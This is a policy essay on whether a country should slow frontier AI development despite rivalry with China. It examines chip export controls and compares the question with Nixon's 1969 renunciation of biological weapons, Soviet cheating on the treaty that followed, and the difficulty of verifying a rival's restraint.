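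*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that inferior chips may be good enough. A chip that does a quarter as much work for the same electricity can still run models more cheaply where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. Cheap power helps China, but it doesn't solve a shortage of chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have to make several times as many chips to provide the same compute, and it already struggles to produce enough.

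### Efficiency

Better methods let developers do more with the chips they have. In November, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters (also called weights). The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that such gains close a compute gap only if they help the developer with fewer chips more than its competitor. If both use the same technique, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. American companies can read Chinese papers and study open-weight models, so both sides get many of these gains.

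A constant ratio of American to Chinese computing power would protect the American lead, but better methods would still let China develop a dangerous capability eventually, as they would under a fixed cap on training compute. Denying chips to a rival can therefore give a country more time if it fears falling behind, but if it fears what the rival's AI might do, it has to use that time to prepare.

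### Allies and American consistency

The United States needs other governments to enforce much of its chip export control policy. It tightened its controls in October 2022, but the Netherlands and Japan did not introduce similar ones on chipmaking equipment until 2023. Their companies lost sales to China as a result. If the United States then slowed its own AI companies, it would be asking allies to keep giving up sales to protect a lead that it was choosing to reduce. Some might agree because they also want AI to slow down. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended allocating chips more generously to partners such as India, Israel and Poland, while doing more to stop smuggling to China.

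Taiwan is also a weak point. A Chinese blockade or invasion could stop TSMC's exports to everyone, and the United States, as the biggest buyer, would lose the most chips.

American policy has been unsteady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August the government let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By December it had approved sales of the more powerful H200, for which it wanted 25 per cent, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). The rule against renting came less than a year later. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely future is a muddle between strict and loose controls.

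Some of this inconsistency reflects China's own leverage. China dominates the processing of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* interprets the return of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip to the Chinese market partly as an admission that China's pressure over raw materials had worked. China has also tried to reduce how much it would lose from a chip embargo. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that by September 2025 China's internet regulator had repeatedly told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

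A slowdown that relied on chip controls would have to last through these policy changes. If the United States gave up the controls in a trade deal while its companies were still under a cap, it would be slowing only its own AI development.

### Is it still restraint?

Chip control makes slowing more attractive to a country that thinks only of its own interests. In an earlier example, where the rival's AI had a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster, slowing avoided an expected loss of 7.5 but caused a loss of 10 because the country fell behind. If chip control cut that loss of 10 to 5, slowing would be worthwhile even if the rival did nothing in return.

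It is less clear that a rival should see this as restraint. The states that gave up weapons accepted that their rivals might keep theirs, whereas a country that slows while denying chips to others is trying to stay ahead. A country that wanted to dominate the world with less risk of an accident might do the same. The slowing country's caution reduces the danger from its own models, but a rival can learn little from it about what the country would do with its power.

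Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, places chip controls in the tradition of American export controls on weapons of mass destruction, which gives their supporters a respectable precedent. But those earlier controls became part of a bargain under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states that gave up the bomb could have civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. The controls on AI chips restrict hospitals and factories as well as armies, and they offer China nothing comparable in return. An American slowdown could become part of a similar bargain if Washington also offered China chips in return for slowing too.

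Chinese officials and state media see little restraint so far. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) calls the American strategy "technological containment", and Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, as mtslive's *America First* notes. Several Chinese analysts were equally suspicious of the American calls to slow down. Some Western critics partly agree. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls to a belief that whoever first builds human-level AI wins everything. Under that belief, a rival cannot feel safe in second place.

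Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The history of embargoes gives some reason for concern. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil to stop its conquests in Asia, and Japan's leaders chose to go to war before their stocks ran out. Losing access to new chips is less urgent than losing oil because existing chips keep working, and China, facing a nuclear power, has far more to lose from war than Japan did. But a total cut-off would threaten China most when AI seemed about to become decisive, which is also when supporters of pacing most want the United States to slow.

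## Which weapons precedent comes closest to AI?

Germ weapons are more like AI than nuclear weapons are. A nuclear programme needs uranium, large plants and usually a test explosion, all of which outsiders can look for. But a laboratory that develops an anthrax vaccine uses much the same skills and equipment as one that makes anthrax weapons. Much of the knowledge is public, and an accident can kill people in or near the laboratory. The United States still gave up its biological weapons in November 1969, although its intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had the means to make them.

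### What Nixon ended and what he kept

The American programme was small by then. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret review for the president, put its cost at $36.4 million a year, about 0.05 per cent of defence spending. The armed forces had eight aircraft sprayers for germs and no missiles that could deliver them.

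Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced both lethal germs and those that only disable people temporarily. It limited the programme to defensive research, such as immunisation and safety, and required the CIA to keep monitoring other countries. It also allowed research into offensive uses where scientists needed it to develop a defence.

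AI safety researchers need a similar exception, because they have to study how models deceive people or break into computers. The biological exception later raised doubts about compliance. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) notes press reports of secret American projects, including a plan to engineer a potentially deadlier anthrax, which some officials feared might violate the treaty against biological weapons.

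The Defense Department planned to halve its spending on biological research and hand its main laboratories and production plant to the health department. Officials had estimated that restarting from scratch would take two to three years. An AI company could resume research within days or weeks, so in this respect a country risks less by slowing AI than Nixon did by giving up biological weapons.

When Nixon extended the ban to toxins three months later, the army held 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a bacterial poison that makes people temporarily ill. The Defense Department could make toxins only by growing bacteria, so keeping toxin weapons would have required plants much like the ones it had just agreed to give up. Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made, which made the ban clearer while giving up little. A government that wanted an equally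 clear limit on AI might have to restrict ordinary commercial models, which would mean giving up far more.

### The reasons in the secret papers

In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, summarised four options:

| Option | Staff's judgement | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lethal germ weapons | Unacceptable political cost, with no military advantage to offset it | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services |
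| Keep only germs that disable | High political cost; useful mainly for striking first at a poorly defended enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep research on both attack and defence | High political cost and doubtful military use | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| Keep research on defence only | Enough to meet the threat | Every agency except the Joint Chiefs |

The staff accepted that germs could kill, since a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but doubted that a nuclear power had any use for them. The effects were hard to predict, victims would take time to fall ill, and germs would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war. Lethal germs therefore had "no clearly defined military utility".

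*Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, offers the more cynical explanation that Nixon may have played down the value of germ weapons to discourage poorer countries from acquiring them. Secret field trials had shown how many people the weapons could kill. That could explain the public message, but officials also rated the weapons as nearly useless in papers they never expected those countries to read.

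The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson thought it foolish for a country with nuclear weapons to pioneer germ warfare, which was so cheap that almost anyone could copy it (Cross 2021). This is a reason to stop even if germ weapons work well. His reports reached Nixon through Henry Kissinger, a former colleague. The argument partly carries over to AI. Few countries can afford to develop a frontier model, but its abilities appear in open-weight models within months and become cheaper every year, so a leader that improves its models' hacking skills eventually helps criminals as well. But those skills also help defenders find and repair flaws, a kind of benefit that a stock of anthrax doesn't have.

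Nixon's decision on chemical weapons, announced the same day, helps show which reasons mattered. He promised not to use them first but kept about 30,000 tons of chemical agents so that the United States could retaliate. As with biological weapons, the rival was the Soviet Union, and civilian factories could make the weapons. But officials saw a battlefield use for chemical weapons and believed that the Soviet bloc was ahead of NATO. They also listed the loss of a bargaining lever as an argument against scrapping the stock unilaterally. Nixon kept chemical weapons because he thought he might need them, while he had no need to match a rival's biological weapons. The comparison is imperfect because chemicals don't multiply and their effects are easier to contain.

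The decision also made political sense. The United States had been criticised for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review partly because he expected more criticism. Giving up germ weapons let Nixon appear as a peacemaker while the army went on using tear gas and herbicides.

### Did the danger to the owner matter?

In his 1969 *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents), Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His officials treated this mainly as a military drawback, and they did not all agree that the effects were uncontrollable. According to a footnote in their review, tests suggested that the effects of smaller attacks could be controlled.

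Fatal accidents did not make the Soviet Union give up its biological weapons programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes how the deputy director of a military institute caught plague in 1937 while developing a vaccine, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. The government moved the institute to an island and the work continued. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme.

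Defensive research can also be dangerous. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory had sent them, though an independent panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it.

In the earlier worked example, a country slows AI to reduce its own risk of disaster. That motive probably played only a small part in 1969. It could be stronger for AI because the accidents of 2026 were public, and the companies whose systems the models entered had good reason to complain. But the Soviet record suggests that a government that wants a technology badly enough will respond to accidents with better precautions and more secrecy.

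### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July 1969. American officials saw that the draft had no on-site inspections and that the United States could not detect violations on its own. They also recognised that if the country was going to keep only a research programme anyway, an unreliable treaty would leave it no less secure than no treaty. Nixon's unilateral decision to limit the country to research therefore made it easier to accept a treaty that nobody could verify.

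Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the British draft included on-site verification and that American and Soviet negotiators removed it, but the 1969 review mentions only a procedure for investigating complaints through the United Nations. Either way, the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, provided for no inspectors. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

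By then the Soviet leadership had already decided to cheat. At the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the weapons programme. Smithson reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that it grew to between 40 and 50 sites with about 65,000 staff. Much of it operated under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation whose plants also made medicines. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

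Western governments learned little about the programme until a senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close it, without success.

This history fits well with Vaynman and Volpe's theory that states struggle to police technologies with many civilian uses. The programme also gives reason to doubt that a secret AI project would have to be small. But frontier AI is easier to spot in one respect. Smithson notes that a germ weapons plant has few outward signs, whereas a large data centre needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

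Inspections might have worked better than the negotiators assumed. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors uncovered an Iraqi biological weapons programme hidden among civilian facilities. But Iraq had just lost a war and was in a poor position to refuse inspection. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposal to add monitoring to the convention because it doubted the monitoring would work and worried about exposing its defensive research and companies' confidential information. AI companies face the same conflict between inspection and secrecy.

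### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

Russia has kept the relevant archives closed, so historians rely mainly on former scientists, few of whom knew how the leadership made its decisions.

Zilinskas emphasises the ambitions of Soviet biologists. Their field had fallen behind because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, had suppressed genetics for decades. Some scientists decided to "play the military card", promising better weapons to get money for genetic engineering. The most influential was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who was well connected in the Kremlin. According to Smithson, Soviet commanders came to consider germ weapons less important in the late 1960s as their nuclear forces grew. They were moving towards the American view until Ovchinnikov persuaded them that new methods would make the weapons more useful.

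If this explanation is right, American restraint did not cause the expansion and could hardly have prevented it. The explanation would also mean that a judgement about a weapon's value can go out of date. Nixon's advisers assessed germs much like those found in nature, while Ovchinnikov promised engineered ones. AI changes much faster than biology did, so a government that decided it could tolerate second place would have to reconsider that decision every few months.

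Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped, because the United States misled them. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet decision.

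Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. But in a 2012 history, he and Zilinskas suggested that the deception may have led to a "massive expansion" of work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The two views are compatible, because leaders who had already chosen to cheat could still have made more anthrax because they believed the Americans were doing the same. Leitenberg also points out that the Central Committee documents he has seen never mention the deception, but this is weak evidence, since the documents date from 1986 to 1992.

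It is hard to tell what Soviet leaders believed. Smithson reports that scientists with low clearance heard that they were defending the country against an aggressive American programme. That may have been a cover story, because those with higher clearance learned that their work was offensive. Soviet intelligence never found an American site that could have housed such a programme. Wampler thinks revelations such as the CIA's hidden stock of germs and toxins probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. But that stock came to light only in 1975, so the news can only have helped keep the programme going. Doubt that the United States had ended its own programme probably made the Soviet one easier to justify but was not its main cause.

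American restraint may also have made cheating more tempting. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, described germ weapons as a cheap way to gain a surprise advantage over the United States. That advantage would be greater against a country that had given up its own germ weapons. But the Soviet programme began in 1928, long before the American one, and no available document shows that the Soviet leadership reasoned this way in 1971.

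The Soviet Union benefited from earlier American work. Leitenberg finds that nearly every direction of its research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* mentions a small Soviet bomb that closely resembled one of the many designs the United States declassified in the 1970s. The Soviet programme did not slow when the Americans stopped. It used their work and then went further with genetic engineering.

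The Soviet case counts against the hope that Chinese AI companies would slow down because they had less to copy. But Soviet biologists did not need advanced chips, and they were not following a leader that released something new every few months. The case also suggests that a country that slows should keep protecting the work it has done.

### How much cheating can a country tolerate?

Suppose that stopping is worth B to a country, and that the country loses D if its rival secretly carries on, which happens with probability q. It should stop if

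B > q × D.

If B is 10 and D is 5, the country should stop even if it is certain that the rival will cheat. If D is 50, it should stop only if the chance of cheating is below 20 per cent. Being unable to tell whether the rival is cheating therefore matters a great deal in the second case but hardly at all in the first. Nixon was roughly in the first case when he gave up germ weapons. He told the public that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to an enemy who cheated, and his officials thought the United States did not need germ weapons to deter a germ attack.

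Events mostly proved them right. Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The weapons could reach Europe and China, so America's allies bore more of the risk than the United States did. The United States also did not know about most of the Soviet expansion for nearly two decades, so it never chose to tolerate an expansion on this scale.

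B is harder to estimate for AI. Nixon was closing army laboratories that no large industry depended on. A government that slowed AI would have to subtract from B the income and services it was postponing.

D would also be larger. A country a few months behind in AI would still have its nuclear weapons, so it would not be defenceless. But those weapons would not help it win back customers, and they are poorly suited to countering a rival that is better at breaking into computer networks. If AI came close to building its own successors, or made nuclear forces easier to find and disable, even a short lag might be intolerable.

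Nixon's reasoning therefore applies best to a slowdown that uses up only part of a lead, because a rival that cheats then gets closer without getting ahead. But the country would have to discover the cheating far sooner than the United States did. Nearly 18 years passed between the Soviet decision and the 1989 defection, while the country in the earlier example, which halved its speed with an eight-month lead, had only 16 months before a cheating rival caught up.
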